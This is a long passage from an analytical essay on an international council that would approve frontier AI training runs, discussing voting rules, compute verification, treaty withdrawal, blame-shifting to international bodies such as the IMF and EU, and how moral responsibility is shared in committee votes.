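Extra voting weight has a more gradual effect. If A holds a share *w* of all votes and approval needs a share *q*, A must win a fraction (*q* − *w*) / (1 − *w*) of the other members' votes. Under a two-thirds rule with 15 members holding one vote each, A needs nine of the other 14 votes, or 64 per cent. If A held 30 per cent of all votes, it would need 52 per cent of the rest, and if it held half, it would need a third of the rest. With two-thirds of all votes, A could approve its own projects alone.

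A state with leading developers could probably demand some such advantage as a condition of joining. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that the United States opposed even a global regulatory body when the Security Council discussed AI in September.

### Whether anyone would notice

The data centres required for frontier training are hard to hide. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, describes a scheme that would take advantage of this. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run. The company that rents out the computing power would check that notification before giving the developer access.

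This would work best against a developer acting without its government's knowledge, but in the example, A's government wants the project. If the data centre is in A, its owner is subject to A's law, and ministers could order it to keep quiet. Outsiders would then need their own evidence, perhaps from chips that report their use or from whistleblowers. The Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree widely about such chips. Optimists think they would cost tens of millions of dollars and take two years to reach production at scale, while pessimists think rival states could not use them to check on each other. A developer could also rent computing capacity in a country outside the scheme.

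Good monitoring of computing power can reveal how large a run is and where it takes place, but current techniques can't reliably show outsiders what is going on inside a model. The council could therefore enforce a refusal more easily than an approval with conditions. It might detect a secret run of 1e26 FLOP but not know whether the company had carried out the three months of extra tests it promised.

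If the approval covers deployment, customers will notice an unapproved product as soon as the company sells it, but not a model that the developer uses only internally, like the one behind the Medicare break-in.

A government that detects a violation may still fail to respond effectively. After the First World War, the Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of warships, and several parties cheated. One Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent heavier than announced. According to the history that Downs and colleagues cite, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew of or suspected.

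### What approval tells the public

Voters can punish a government for going ahead without approval, though they seldom know whether a project is safe. Ministers know more, but those who want the project will call it safe whether or not it is. The council's decision could help voters if its members know something about the project and don't share the ministers' motives.

Political scientists developed this idea to explain why governments that could go to war alone still ask the Security Council first. Alexander Thompson, in *Coercion Through IOs* (2006), argued that approval by a body with varied members reassures foreign governments and their publics about a state's aims. Terrence Chapman, in *International Security Institutions, Domestic Politics, and Institutional Legitimacy* (2007), added that approval is more informative when it comes from members usually reluctant to give it. Songying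 Fang's *The Informational Role of International Institutions and Domestic Politics* (2008) used a formal model to show how an institution that can't compel a leader might still influence her choice, because her voters learn from what the institution says.

Voters can learn much more about a project's safety from a sceptical council's approval than from a lenient council's. Suppose, as an invented example, that voters think a project is as likely to be safe as unsafe. A sceptical council approves 60 per cent of safe projects and 10 per cent of unsafe ones. Out of 100 projects, half of them safe, it approves on average 30 safe projects and five unsafe ones, so the probability that an approved project is safe is 30 out of 35, or 86 per cent. A lenient council approves 95 per cent of safe projects and 90 per cent of unsafe ones. Out of the same 100 projects, it approves on average 47.5 safe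 projects and 45 unsafe ones, so its approval raises the probability only from 50 to 51 per cent.

| Council | Safe projects approved | Unsafe projects approved | Chance of safety after approval | Chance of safety after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Sceptical | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| Hostile to A | 40% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

A refusal looks about equally bad whichever council issues it, but the lenient council refuses fewer than eight projects in 100, while the sceptical one refuses 65. The lenient council will therefore rarely embarrass A's government, but it can't do much to reassure A's voters either.

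The third council refuses more often than it approves, but it refuses out of rivalry, so its decisions carry no information about safety. Strictness alone therefore does not make a council's approval informative. After an approval, voters should multiply their initial odds by the ratio between the council's two approval rates, which is six for the sceptical council, just over one for the lenient one, and exactly one for the hostile one. After any refusal, A's ministers would have an obvious reason to say that the council was hostile, and voters would have to decide whether to believe them.

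Voters who already trust their government are harder to persuade. If they are 90 per cent sure at first that the project is safe, a refusal by the sceptical council lowers their confidence only to 80 per cent. A government with many such supporters could ignore the council and lose less support than one whose voters are undecided.

A rival explanation does not require the council to have any expertise. Erik Voeten, in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force* (2005), argued that people value the Security Council's approval as a sign that the major powers have agreed to tolerate an action. On that view, A's voters would learn from the approval of an AI project that other powers were unlikely to retaliate, but they would learn very little about the model. The council could then constrain A even without good testers, provided its members included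 states able to hurt A.

### The Security Council and the use of force

There is some evidence that the American public responds to Security Council approval. Presidents usually become more popular for a while when the United States gets into an international crisis. Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter, in *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally 'Round the Flag Effect* (2004), found that in American disputes from 1945 to 2001, the president's approval rating rose by up to nine points more when the Security Council supported the American use of force. Support from regional organisations had no comparable effect. The Council seldom supported American use of force in those years, so the estimate depends heavily on a few crises. Presidents may also have asked for approval mainly when their case was already popular.

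Experiments avoid that second problem because the researchers decide who hears about the approval. Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and colleagues, in *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (2011), asked Americans about an imaginary military intervention in East Timor and varied whether international organisations backed it. The backing increased support mainly among people who had little confidence in the president or who valued the organisations. This fits the calculation above, in which trusting voters learn less from an approval. However, survey answers have no consequences for the people who give them, and most voters care about several things besides one foreign intervention.

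Approval ratings also don't translate directly into decisions. In two prominent cases, governments went to war after failing to get the Council's approval. The Council's authorisation also affects legal responsibility, but these cases show how much acting without it hurts a government politically.

In March 1999 NATO began 78 days of bombing Yugoslavia to stop its campaign in Kosovo. Russia and China opposed the use of force and could have vetoed any Security Council resolution to authorise it, so NATO went ahead without one. Two days after the bombing started, Russia supported a draft resolution demanding that it stop, and the Council rejected the draft by 12 votes to three. NATO's governments faced only modest consequences, partly because they could point instead to the agreement of 19 allies. If the AI council refused approval, A's government could similarly get a group of friendly states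 to test the model and declare it safe.

Invading Iraq without the Security Council's approval was more expensive. The United States and Britain spent months seeking the Council's support, and with Spain they proposed a resolution that would have cleared the way for war. They gave it up on 17 March 2003, when it was clear that they lacked the votes and France had said it would oppose them. The invasion began three days later. Turkey's parliament had already failed to approve a plan for American troops to attack from Turkish soil. Other governments covered about $54 billion of the roughly $61 billion cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had authorised, but American taxpayers paid for most of the war that began in 2003.

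President George W. Bush won re-election the next year. The lack of approval did not stop an American government that badly wanted to go to war, but it made the war harder and more expensive. It may also have delayed the war, although moving the troops into place took months too.

These two wars show that a powerful state can openly go ahead without approval and survive the consequences, so the fourth premise can be false even when the third is certainly true. They can't show how often the requirement works, because a government that expects a refusal and quietly drops its plan leaves much less evidence than one that invades.

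### Leaving the treaty

A's government could also avoid open defiance by withdrawing. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how an agreement to cap the computing power used in training might end. Finke assumes that China and NATO's members sign it, and that none of them can switch off another's data centres. The great powers would then face only minor material penalties for a breach and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Even that motive might weaken if advanced AI made a state less dependent on trade with others.

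Many arms treaties let a state leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the state itself judges whether they have. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice, START required six, and the treaty banning nuclear weapons requires twelve. Finke recommends four months for AI, which would be shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. He reasons that a state outside the treaty might suddenly acquire enough chips to match the leaders. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the members should be able to respond within that time.

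With such a clause, a refusal binds A for only four months, unless A would lose a lot by leaving. That is less time than some frontier projects take to prepare. A's ministers could give notice of withdrawal on the day they apply, and cancel it if the council approves. Knowing this, other members who wanted to keep A in the treaty might approve a project they would otherwise have refused, which weakens the second premise even if A never leaves.

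States do use these withdrawal clauses. The United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and has left the Paris climate agreement twice. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although many other members don't recognise the withdrawal. In practice, that dispute has mattered less than North Korea's nuclear weapons.

Leaving out the exit clause would help somewhat. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave a treaty that has no such clause only if all the parties consent, the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but only under strict conditions. Finke would leave out the clause if no state outside the treaty had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. He cites the relative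 success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which nobody could leave for about 14 years. That is a strange precedent, because the parties cheated on the treaty instead. Without a lawful exit, A's government would have to choose between obeying the treaty and breaking it, and the IMF research suggests that an open breach somewhat damages a government's reputation.

### When only a few states have frontier developers

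One reason to doubt that findings about 133 IMF members apply to a handful of AI powers is the lack of comparable countries. Simmons and Hopkins needed more than 1,600 stretches of national history to find good comparisons for fewer than 50 signings. If the United States joined an AI treaty, there would be no similar country outside it to show what the United States would otherwise have done. Researchers would have to rely on internal documents instead.

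The mechanism may not carry over to AI either. Simmons thinks Article VIII works because investors can take their business to another country, and she found that governments were more likely to break the promise when their neighbours did. Customers who want the best AI model have very few countries to choose from, so those who disapproved of A's conduct might keep buying from its companies because the alternatives were worse.

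The stakes are also higher. Downs and colleagues use a model to illustrate why deeper agreements need heavier penalties. Two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to reduce them. If either cheats, the other punishes it by returning to high tariffs for a time. A 5 per cent reduction holds if the punishment lasts two rounds. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. In their example, no cut larger than about 37 per cent can hold, even if the punishment lasts for ever.

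These figures describe an imaginary pair of states, but the reasoning applies to AI. The punishment works only if the cheater cares about later rounds. A government that expected one unapproved training run to give it a lasting lead might think later rounds would hardly matter. Deterring such a run would require a penalty as large as the expected gain, regardless of how much harm the run did to others.

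Having only a few AI powers creates one strong deterrent. If A went ahead without approval, its main rival would probably stop obeying the council too, and A would lose the protection the treaty gave it. One breach could end a treaty with two leading members, though it may change little in one with 133 members. This deterrent doesn't depend on voters or on the council's reputation. It is weaker if A believes it would win an open race, and Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

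A less powerful host government is easier to bind. If its developer depends on imported chips or on data centres abroad, the other members can cut off its access, and the government may have no practical way to go ahead with the project. The leading AI power would be harder to stop, particularly if it also controlled the supply of chips. The main deterrents to ignoring a refusal would then have to be its own voters and its rival's response.

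## Whether governments can pass blame to an international body

A's voters matter after an approval as well as after a refusal. Suppose the council approves the project, and the system that damages public services in B also shuts down hospitals in A for a week. If angry voters accept the council's approval as an excuse, the approval has protected A's ministers from blame, whether or not it made the system safer.

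Political scientists have long suspected that politicians delegate decisions partly to get this protection. Morris Fiorina, in *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms* (1982), asked why the US Congress so often hands a problem to a regulatory agency instead of writing detailed rules. A legislator who votes for a detailed rule has to answer to everyone the rule hurts. If he votes for an agency with a vague mandate, he can join his voters in complaining about the agency's decisions. He also loses some of the credit for its successes, so delegation suits him best when voters would notice a policy's harms more than its benefits.

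Christopher Hood, in *The Blame Game* (2011), describes delegation as one of several ways officials protect themselves from blame. They can also manage how the public hears about a failure, or follow procedures that leave little to criticise. Requiring international approval combines delegation with procedure, since a minister can say both that the international body agreed and that her department followed the rules.

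International bodies look especially useful for passing blame because voters know little about them. Roland Vaubel, in *A Public Choice Approach to International Organization* (1986), argued that national politicians use them for work that would be unpopular at home. The standard example is the IMF, which lends to governments in financial trouble on conditions such as spending cuts and tax rises. James Vreeland, in *The IMF and Economic Development* (2003), argued that some governments want the conditions more than the money. Uruguay had ample foreign reserves when it turned to the IMF in 1990, but its president wanted reforms that his opponents could block. After the agreement, blocking them also meant defying the IMF and alarming investors.

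This puts pressure on opponents but does not necessarily protect the government from blame. A president might pass his reforms with the IMF's help and still lose the next election to people who opposed them.

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (1998), described a related use, which they called laundering. An action that people would reject from a single state may become acceptable when it comes through an organisation that seems independent. A poor country might accept conditions from the World Bank that it would refuse from its former colonial ruler. Laundering reduces the number of people who object, whereas blame-shifting changes whom they blame. It also depends on the organisation appearing independent, so if everybody knew that A controlled the council, the council's approval would do little to make A's project more acceptable.

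### Scapegoats and smokescreens

If the council becomes a scapegoat, people believe it is at fault. A smokescreen involves so many bodies in the decision that people can't tell whom to blame, and some stop trying. EU governments had both kinds of protection from blame when they left the Commission to decide on genetically modified crops and the weedkiller glyphosate.

Even if a government uses an international body to hide from the public who made a decision, an inquiry with access to the documents might easily establish who made it. In that case, responsibility for the decision was never really diffuse.

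A government will find it hard to use an international body as a scapegoat and a smokescreen at once, because a minister who attacks the council on television draws attention to a project she hopes people will lose interest in. The two also leave different evidence. Successful scapegoating raises the body's share of the criticism and lowers the government's. A smokescreen works if there is less criticism overall, or if critics aim it at something vague such as "Brussels", and the government's share of what remains may not change.

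### Punishment in the laboratory

Economists have studied scapegoating with games in which players can punish each other by taking away real money. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher, in *Shifting the Blame* (2012), used groups of four: a chooser, a deputy and two receivers. The chooser could give everyone five points, or give nine each to herself and the deputy and one to each receiver. Alternatively, she could let the deputy choose between the same two splits. Afterwards, one receiver, picked at random, could pay a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

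When the chooser picked the selfish split herself, receivers punished her heavily and the deputy very little, although the deputy had gained just as much. When she delegated and the deputy picked the selfish split, the deputy got most of the punishment, and the chooser got some, but much less than if she had picked it herself. Choosers seem to have expected this, because they delegated more often in sessions where receivers could punish.

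It is arguably reasonable to blame a deputy who could have picked the fair split and did not, but receivers also blamed a deputy who had no fair option. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (2013), by Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman, the deputy could choose only between two unfair splits, so a chooser who delegated made a fair result impossible. Receivers still punished her less than a chooser who picked an unfair split directly, and she ended up with more money. They punished the deputy more than they did when the chooser had decided alone.

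In another version of this game, the deputy could only start a random draw between the two unfair splits, and receivers did not punish him more for doing so. Apparently, he attracted blame when he chose a split himself, even though his choice made no difference to fairness.

Lucas Coffman's *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (2011) found a similar effect among onlookers who had lost nothing. They punished a player less for keeping money from a poorer player when the transaction went through an intermediary, even if the intermediary was completely passive. In a separate study, people also gave smaller rewards for charitable giving when an intermediary was more noticeable. This result supports Fiorina's suspicion that a politician who delegates gives up credit as well as blame.

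Shifting blame is easier in these games than it would be for A's ministers after a real approval. Choosers who delegated gave up the decision completely, whereas A's government would apply for the approval, vote for it, and keep the power to stop the company afterwards. A more realistic game would require both the chooser and the deputy to agree to an unfair split. Either could then have prevented it, and it isn't obvious that receivers would excuse the chooser. Players in these games also know who did what, so the results can't show how blame shifts when responsibility is obscured.

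### Where European newspapers put the blame

Many researchers thought the EU would be ideal for hiding who is responsible for a decision, since its decisions involve national governments, the Commission, a parliament and sometimes a court. In *Blaming Europe?* (2014), Sara Hobolt and James Tilley studied whether voters can still tell who is responsible. According to *European Blame Games*, by Heinkelmann-Wild, Rittberger and colleagues, Hobolt and Tilley found that people tend to think EU institutions and national governments are equally in charge, whichever of them really is. Voters also had trouble holding anyone in particular responsible for EU policy at elections. In other research, people's answers about who was responsible depended on what they already thought of the EU.

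Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues are more optimistic. They accept that people are confused at first, but argue that they learn who did what from the public row that follows. Opposition parties, journalists and foreign governments offer competing accounts, and politicians who make absurd accusations damage their own reputations. Blame should therefore move towards those who were responsible, at least when their role is simple enough to explain.

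To test this, they looked at coverage of ten EU policy failures in eight quality newspapers from Germany, France, Austria and Britain. They collected statements in which somebody blamed a named political actor for the failure. Four of the cases form two pairs, one in foreign policy and one in climate policy.

| Case | What went wrong | Statements | Share blaming individual governments |
|---|---|---|---|
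| Libya, 2011 | The EU could not agree to intervene | 100 | 57% |
| Sanctions on Russia from 2014 | The EU agreed on a policy that critics thought poor | 197 | 31% |
| Emissions trading | The EU agreed on a policy that critics thought poor | 147 | 14% |
| National climate plans | Governments fell short of agreed goals | 130 | 53% |

Individual governments got most of the blame when they had blocked a decision or failed to keep to one. Much of the criticism over Libya went to Germany, which had abstained in the UN Security Council vote on the use of force. When governments had agreed on a policy that worked badly, most critics blamed the EU or its members as a group. The British newspapers did not clearly fit the pattern in either pair.

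How far governments can pass on blame also depends on the institution. In May 2010, the euro countries began rescuing indebted members through funds their governments controlled. Over the next year, seven newspapers carried 112 statements of blame, 62 per cent of them blaming member states and 8 per cent the European Central Bank, which is independent of those states. In 2012 the bank announced that it might buy the bonds of troubled countries. In the year after July 2012, the newspapers carried 89 such statements, 34 per cent blaming member states and 43 per cent the bank. Germany's finance minister was among the bank's critics.

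Here the bank does look like a scapegoat, since member states received fewer complaints and a smaller share of the total. But the critics had a new policy to complain about, and the bank had in fact decided on it. The drop may also be partly due to the crisis becoming less severe. So these figures don't show that newspapers stopped blaming governments for the original rescue funds.

European border policy comes closer to a smokescreen. The EU at first relied on its own agency, Frontex, to patrol the Mediterranean, then from 2017 relied increasingly on the Libyan coast guard. Statements of blame in the same newspapers fell from 164 in the first period to 59 in the second, while member states' share of the blame changed little, from 38 to 31 per cent. Journalists still reported that migrants were suffering, but more often as a problem outside Europe for which they blamed nobody. Fewer people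 were arriving by then, which may explain part of the fall in blame.

All these figures are counts of statements in serious newspapers. An accusation by an opposition leader counts the same as one by a little-known economist, and readers may not believe either.

### How often governments blame the IMF

Politicians have an incentive to blame someone outside their own government. Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl, in *Multilevel blame games*, assume that politicians prefer to blame targets at a different level of governance from their own, but that their institutions limit which targets they can blame. A government with an IMF loan, for example, can blame the IMF, which is foreign and unpopular.

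Heinkelmann-Wild, Hunter and Shim (2024), in *Perfect Scapegoats?*, examined how often leaders blame the IMF. They collected 3,349 speeches by heads of government in Argentina, Ecuador, Greece, Ireland, South Korea, Sri Lanka and Ukraine, covering nine large IMF programmes between 1997 and 2023. They found 824 statements about the IMF and read each one to classify it as blaming the IMF, defending it or neutral. Neutral statements were the most common, and leaders defended the IMF more often than they blamed it.

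The main deterrent to blaming the IMF seems to be financial, since doing so may frighten investors whose money the government needs and make the next loan harder to negotiate. Governments with more foreign debt or larger IMF loans defended the IMF more often, even after accounting for differences between countries. Left-wing governments, whose supporters tend to oppose austerity, were more likely to blame it. Under Argentina's Néstor Kirchner, the share of statements that blamed the IMF rose from 43 per cent in 2003 to 74 per cent in 2005, when he refused a new programme.

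Governments that had signed the programme themselves also blamed the IMF less often, in 8 per cent of their statements compared with 26 per cent for other governments. It is awkward for a government to denounce an agreement it signed. The version that Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues published in 2025 keeps the main conclusion that leaders defend the IMF more than they blame it.

The sample consists of unusually large programmes in countries close to default, whose governments had the most to lose by offending the IMF. Leaders may blame the IMF more freely when they have less to lose. Heads of government may also leave the blaming to junior ministers and party colleagues, whose speeches are not in the data.

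### Whether voters accept the excuse

A leader benefits from blaming the IMF only if people believe her. Abouharb, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Is the IMF a Scapegoat?*, tested this in Kenya, where an IMF programme had brought tax rises and cuts to fuel subsidies. They recruited 1,946 adults through Facebook and showed each one of three invented newspaper articles. The first only described new economic reforms. The second said that the IMF had demanded them and that the government had little choice. The third added that the opposition blamed the government.

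The article blaming the IMF raised support for President William Ruto by 7 to 10 per cent of a standard deviation, a very small effect. When the article included the opposition's reply, the effect shrank by almost half and was no longer statistically significant.

People who had read that the IMF was at fault were less likely to pick Ruto when asked to choose which of the two to blame. But when Abouharb and colleagues let them rate each separately from 0 to 10, they blamed the IMF considerably more and Ruto just as much as before. A poll that makes people choose one can therefore make it look as if blame has shifted when it has only grown. Voters can't remove the IMF at an election, so how much they blame their president probably matters more to him than how they divide blame between him and the IMF.

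These respondents read English and used Facebook, and one short article is a poor substitute for months of political argument. But a second experiment also failed to support the theory. Abouharb, Reinsberg and Heinkelmann-Wild (2026), in *The Scapegoating Hypothesis Revisited*, surveyed people in Pakistan in June 2023. They tested openly blaming the IMF, and saying nothing in the hope that others would blame it. Neither strategy shifted responsibility to the IMF.

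Older surveys from 17 Latin American countries provide more evidence that governments can pass blame to an international body. People often held international bodies and private companies responsible for policy outcomes. Ties to the IMF, and especially foreign debt, tended to make them blame national politicians less. Years of living with foreign creditors may persuade people in a way that reading one article can't. But countries with a lot of foreign debt also differ from others in many other ways, and a survey can't separate these influences as cleanly as an experiment can.

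The closest available evidence on who gets blamed for an AI accident may come from banking. A bank supervisor, like a council that approves training runs, is supposed to stop private companies from taking risks that could hurt everyone. In a summer 2024 experiment, 1,724 adults in Germany considered imaginary bank failures. A taxpayer-funded rescue reduced support for the governing parties by 18 per cent on average, and EU involvement in supervising banks reduced this loss by 11 per cent. So an international supervisor can shield a government from some of the blame, even in a large country with a respected national regulator.

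### When the international body answers back

In *Nicht nur wehrlose Sündenböcke!*, Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl (2020) expect an international organisation that is blamed for a policy to choose its reply according to how much power it had over that policy. Many other theories of blame-shifting assume that international organisations accept blame without replying, because they don't face elections, few people listen to their officials, and they depend on the governments that accuse them.

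If member states controlled the policy, the organisation can mostly ignore the accusation, because others will point out that it is unfair. If the organisation held most of the power, it can't plausibly deny responsibility, so it talks about the duty everyone shares. If power was shared, it attacks the governments, because people might believe the accusation and the governments were also involved.

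They tested this on the European Commission by searching more than a thousand articles, published in nine newspapers between 2010 and 2016, for statements in which the Commission assigned blame for three migration policies. The EU's institutions and member states made the rules for each policy together, but the policies differed in who carried them out.

| Policy | Who carried it out | Statements per 100 articles | Aimed at member states | Combative in tone |
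|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum | Member states | 5 | 100% | 37% |
| External borders | Mainly an EU agency | 10 | 40% | 43% |
| Welfare for other EU citizens | No active step needed | 13 | 100% | 67% |

The Commission was most aggressive over welfare, where Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl classify power as shared. Even over asylum, its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, once said, "Don't criticize Europe, criticize the member states." But the analysis covers only 81 statements, so a few of them could change the percentages noticeably.

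The Commission is also much better at publicity than most international organisations. A new AI council might have only a small press office and little-known officials, but it would have A's application. If A's ministers claimed that the council had assured them the system was safe, its officials could publish the passage in which A's government had told the council it was safe. Strict confidentiality, like that in the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, would prevent this and make the council easier to blame.

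### What A's government would need

The evidence suggests that A's ministers could shift blame only if three conditions were met. Voters would have to see the council making a real choice, as the deputies whom receivers punished did. The council's approval would also have to be news to voters, and the opposition would need to have no good reply. That looks unlikely, because the opposition could answer briefly and accurately on the first day that A's government applied for the approval and voted for it.

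A change of government would make it easier to blame the council. New ministers would have no signature of their own to explain, so they could blame both the council and their predecessors. They would still have reason to be polite to the council if A wanted approval for another project. A government has less to lose by blaming the council if it is thinking of leaving the treaty, or if its developers have nothing to submit for several years.

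Who gets blamed also depends on how the council is set up. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues expect independent international officials to become scapegoats when they make a bad policy, and governments to be blamed when they make it. When both take part, they expect critics to blame whoever carried the policy out. In the example, governments cast the council's votes and A's government supervises the company, so on this theory the blame comes back to A. A's government could much more easily blame an independent director who had made the decision alone.

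None of this research concerns a single catastrophe. Austerity hurts people gradually, and they can argue for years about whether it was necessary. If hospitals shut down for a week, the date and the victims would be known, and there would probably be a public inquiry, which would make it much harder for a government to obscure who was responsible. Secrecy could make this easier again, particularly if ministers said that the details of the model were too dangerous to publish. People who have lost a relative may also want somebody to punish, and it is hard to predict whether they would choose the company, the minister or the council.

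Governments that borrow from the IMF are often desperate, so when they say they had no choice, they are at least partly right. A leading AI power like A would find it harder to claim that a council had pushed it into a project it wanted. The excuse is even weaker in B, because residents there didn't elect A's ministers and may have no reason to trust them. If B's own government voted for the project, they have a second government to be angry with.

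### Blame for an approved harm and a refused benefit

The IMF is more like a council that refuses than one that approves. The IMF makes governments do unpleasant things, whereas an approval lets A's government do what it already wanted to do. Vaubel's theory also concerns unpopular policies, and a refusal can be unpopular if A loses jobs or new medicines because of it.

After a refusal, A's ministers can say, simply and largely truthfully, that they supported the project and the council stopped it. Newspapers treated Germany harshly over Libya because it stood out from governments that wanted to act. Similarly, if the council publishes its votes, A's ministers can name the states that voted no. If the votes are secret, they can still blame the council as a whole.

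If a project the council approved caused harm, the same ministers would have to argue that the council should have stopped them. That criticism may be fair, but it is a poor defence for a government that told the council the project was safe. Their better excuse is still that they relied on the council's expert testers, and an inquiry can check whether they had good reason to do so.

A refusal is also likely to attract less blame than an accident. Patients seldom know that a refused AI system would have found a treatment for them, so most complaints will probably come from the company and its investors, whereas an accident has visible victims. A's ministers may therefore find it easiest to pass on blame for refusals, where they face less of it.

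The Kenyan results suggest some caution even about refusals, since voters might blame both the council and their own government for signing the treaty. But nobody can find out whether a system that was never trained would have been safe, so the government's ministers can go on complaining about the refusal for years.

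## When many take part in an approval, who decided?

Voters can blame the wrong people, so polls and newspapers can't settle who was responsible for an approval. Suppose an inquiry into the hospital shutdown gets all the documents. It finds an application from A's government, a report by the council's testers, and 15 votes in favour. Each member of the council can truthfully say that the project would have passed without its vote.

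So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible. Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Two common answers are to hold whoever is at the top responsible or to hold the whole group responsible. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each official had caused and whether they had done it willingly.

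Thompson said only that the problem is difficult. A stronger argument concludes that nobody is responsible at all:

1. A member is responsible for the approval only if its vote made a difference.
2. When all 15 members vote in favour, no single vote makes a difference, because the project needs only 10.
3. So no member is responsible for the approval.
4. If no member is responsible, nobody is.

### How often one vote decides

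The second premise is usually true even when the council is divided. A's vote changes the result only if exactly nine of the other 14 members approve. If each of them approves with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of this is 2,002 × *p*⁹ × (1 − *p*)⁵, where 2,002 is the number of ways to pick nine members out of 14. A's vote is therefore decisive in 12 per cent of cases when *p* is 0.5 and in under 1 per cent when *p* is 0.9. The chance is never above 22 per cent, whatever the value of *p*.

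However, governments don't vote independently. If four allies always copy A, A's vote determines five votes, which decide the result whenever five to nine of the other ten members approve.

| Chance that each independent member approves | A votes alone | Four allies copy A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 62% |
| 0.9 | 0.8% | 65% |

A powerful state with loyal allies therefore has little basis for claiming that its vote barely counted. Even a small chance of deciding the vote matters when the stakes are high. If a dangerous project would do $10 billion of damage once approved, a state with a 0.8 per cent chance of deciding the vote adds about $80 million to the expected damage by carelessly voting in favour.

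### Whether a vote has to be decisive

The first premise implies that extra support for a dangerous project could clear everyone who supported it, which is hard to believe. If ten members approve the project and five refuse, each of the ten could have stopped it, so all ten are responsible. If the other five had also voted in favour, no single member could have stopped it, so nobody would be responsible.

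In *Voids or Fragmentation*, the philosophers Braham and van Hees use a weaker test of causation. A vote contributes to a result if it is a necessary part of some set of actual votes that would have been enough to produce the result. In the 15–0 vote, the votes of A and any nine other members are enough for approval, but the nine alone are not. A's vote therefore contributed, and so did every other member's.

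Besides causation, Braham and van Hees require that a responsible person can act intentionally and tell right from wrong, and that they had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the result. A council member could have voted no, which meets the last condition even if that vote couldn't have stopped the project. On this account all 15 members are responsible for the approval, and the argument fails at its first premise.

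A contributed much more than its vote. Without its application, there would have been nothing to approve. A's government also supplied the information the other members relied on, and it had to supervise the company afterwards. If it left out a worrying test result, it is no less responsible for that omission because 14 other governments read the incomplete file.

### Cases in which nobody is responsible

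Braham and van Hees use the term "responsibility void" for an outcome for which no individual is responsible. The best-known possible example comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, and a similar case is easy to construct for a council that votes on each question separately.

Suppose the treaty requires a 15-member council to vote separately on whether the model is safe from theft, whether the tests are adequate, and whether the company could shut the system down. Five members doubt the security, another five the tests, and the last five the shutdown plan. Each question passes by ten votes to five, so the council approves the project, although all 15 members think it should fail. Pettit argued that nobody can be responsible for a verdict that everybody opposed.

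Braham and van Hees reply that any member could have stopped the project by voting no on a question that didn't worry it. There is a responsibility void only if such tactical voting is wrong, which they doubt. Their reply seems right for a council whose approval could lead to a disaster, since a government that expects the project to cause serious harm has a better reason to block it than to answer each question accurately. Whoever wrote a procedure without a final vote on the whole plan would also share the responsibility.

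Justified mistakes about how others will vote can create another kind of void. Suppose every member has excellent reason to be certain the others will vote no, and votes yes only to be polite to A. The project passes 15–0, although no member thought their vote could help it pass. Braham and van Hees consider the conditions for such voids so peculiar that committees need not worry about them.

They worry more about people who act separately. Two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and each goes to a different café. Neither had a better plan, so neither is responsible for the failure. A regulator in A and the council's testers could fail similarly if each skipped an expensive test because it assumed the other would run it. Unlike the friends, they could have asked each other, so this would be ordinary negligence by both.

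A more common difficulty, which Braham and van Hees call fragmentation, is that people are responsible for different parts of an outcome. Say the council can approve the project, approve it with three months of extra tests, or refuse it. If it approves the project without the tests, a member that wanted them may be responsible for letting the project go ahead, but not for the missing tests.

Braham and van Hees prove that when there are at least three possible outcomes, no procedure can rule out both voids and fragmentation unless one participant can force any outcome it likes. Many decisions still have neither defect, but a council designed so that somebody is always responsible must sometimes divide responsibility unevenly. Members who want to avoid blame can then argue about their shares. An inquiry with good records could work out the shares, but voters may give up trying to assign blame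 long before it reports.

### When the group is responsible

The argument's last step assumes that only individual members can be responsible. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organised group can also be responsible for a choice if the choice is morally significant, the group can understand and assess the evidence, and it controls what it does. An AI council with its own testers, access to the model and the power to refuse approval would probably qualify, but a yearly meeting of ambassadors with no staff might not.

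Their view helps with disasters like the loss of the British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987, which killed 193 people. The ship sailed with its bow doors open. An official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company, but a prosecution for manslaughter collapsed in 1990, largely because the law then allowed a company to be convicted only if a senior manager was personally guilty of the crime. A badly run company could therefore escape conviction because its failings were spread over many people. Parliament changed that law in 2007.

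Holding the group responsible may lead its members to stop examining their own conduct. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that a group can be responsible when none of its members is. List and Pettit also allow that members can be responsible for their own part in what the group does. So if the AI council was negligent, that doesn't make A's government any less responsible for its own part.

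### Approval by silence

Under the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, silence counts as approval after 30 days and, unlike a vote, may leave no record. The treaty's agency may extend this period as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time, although a state may appeal to the Director or the Executive Council against excessive delay.

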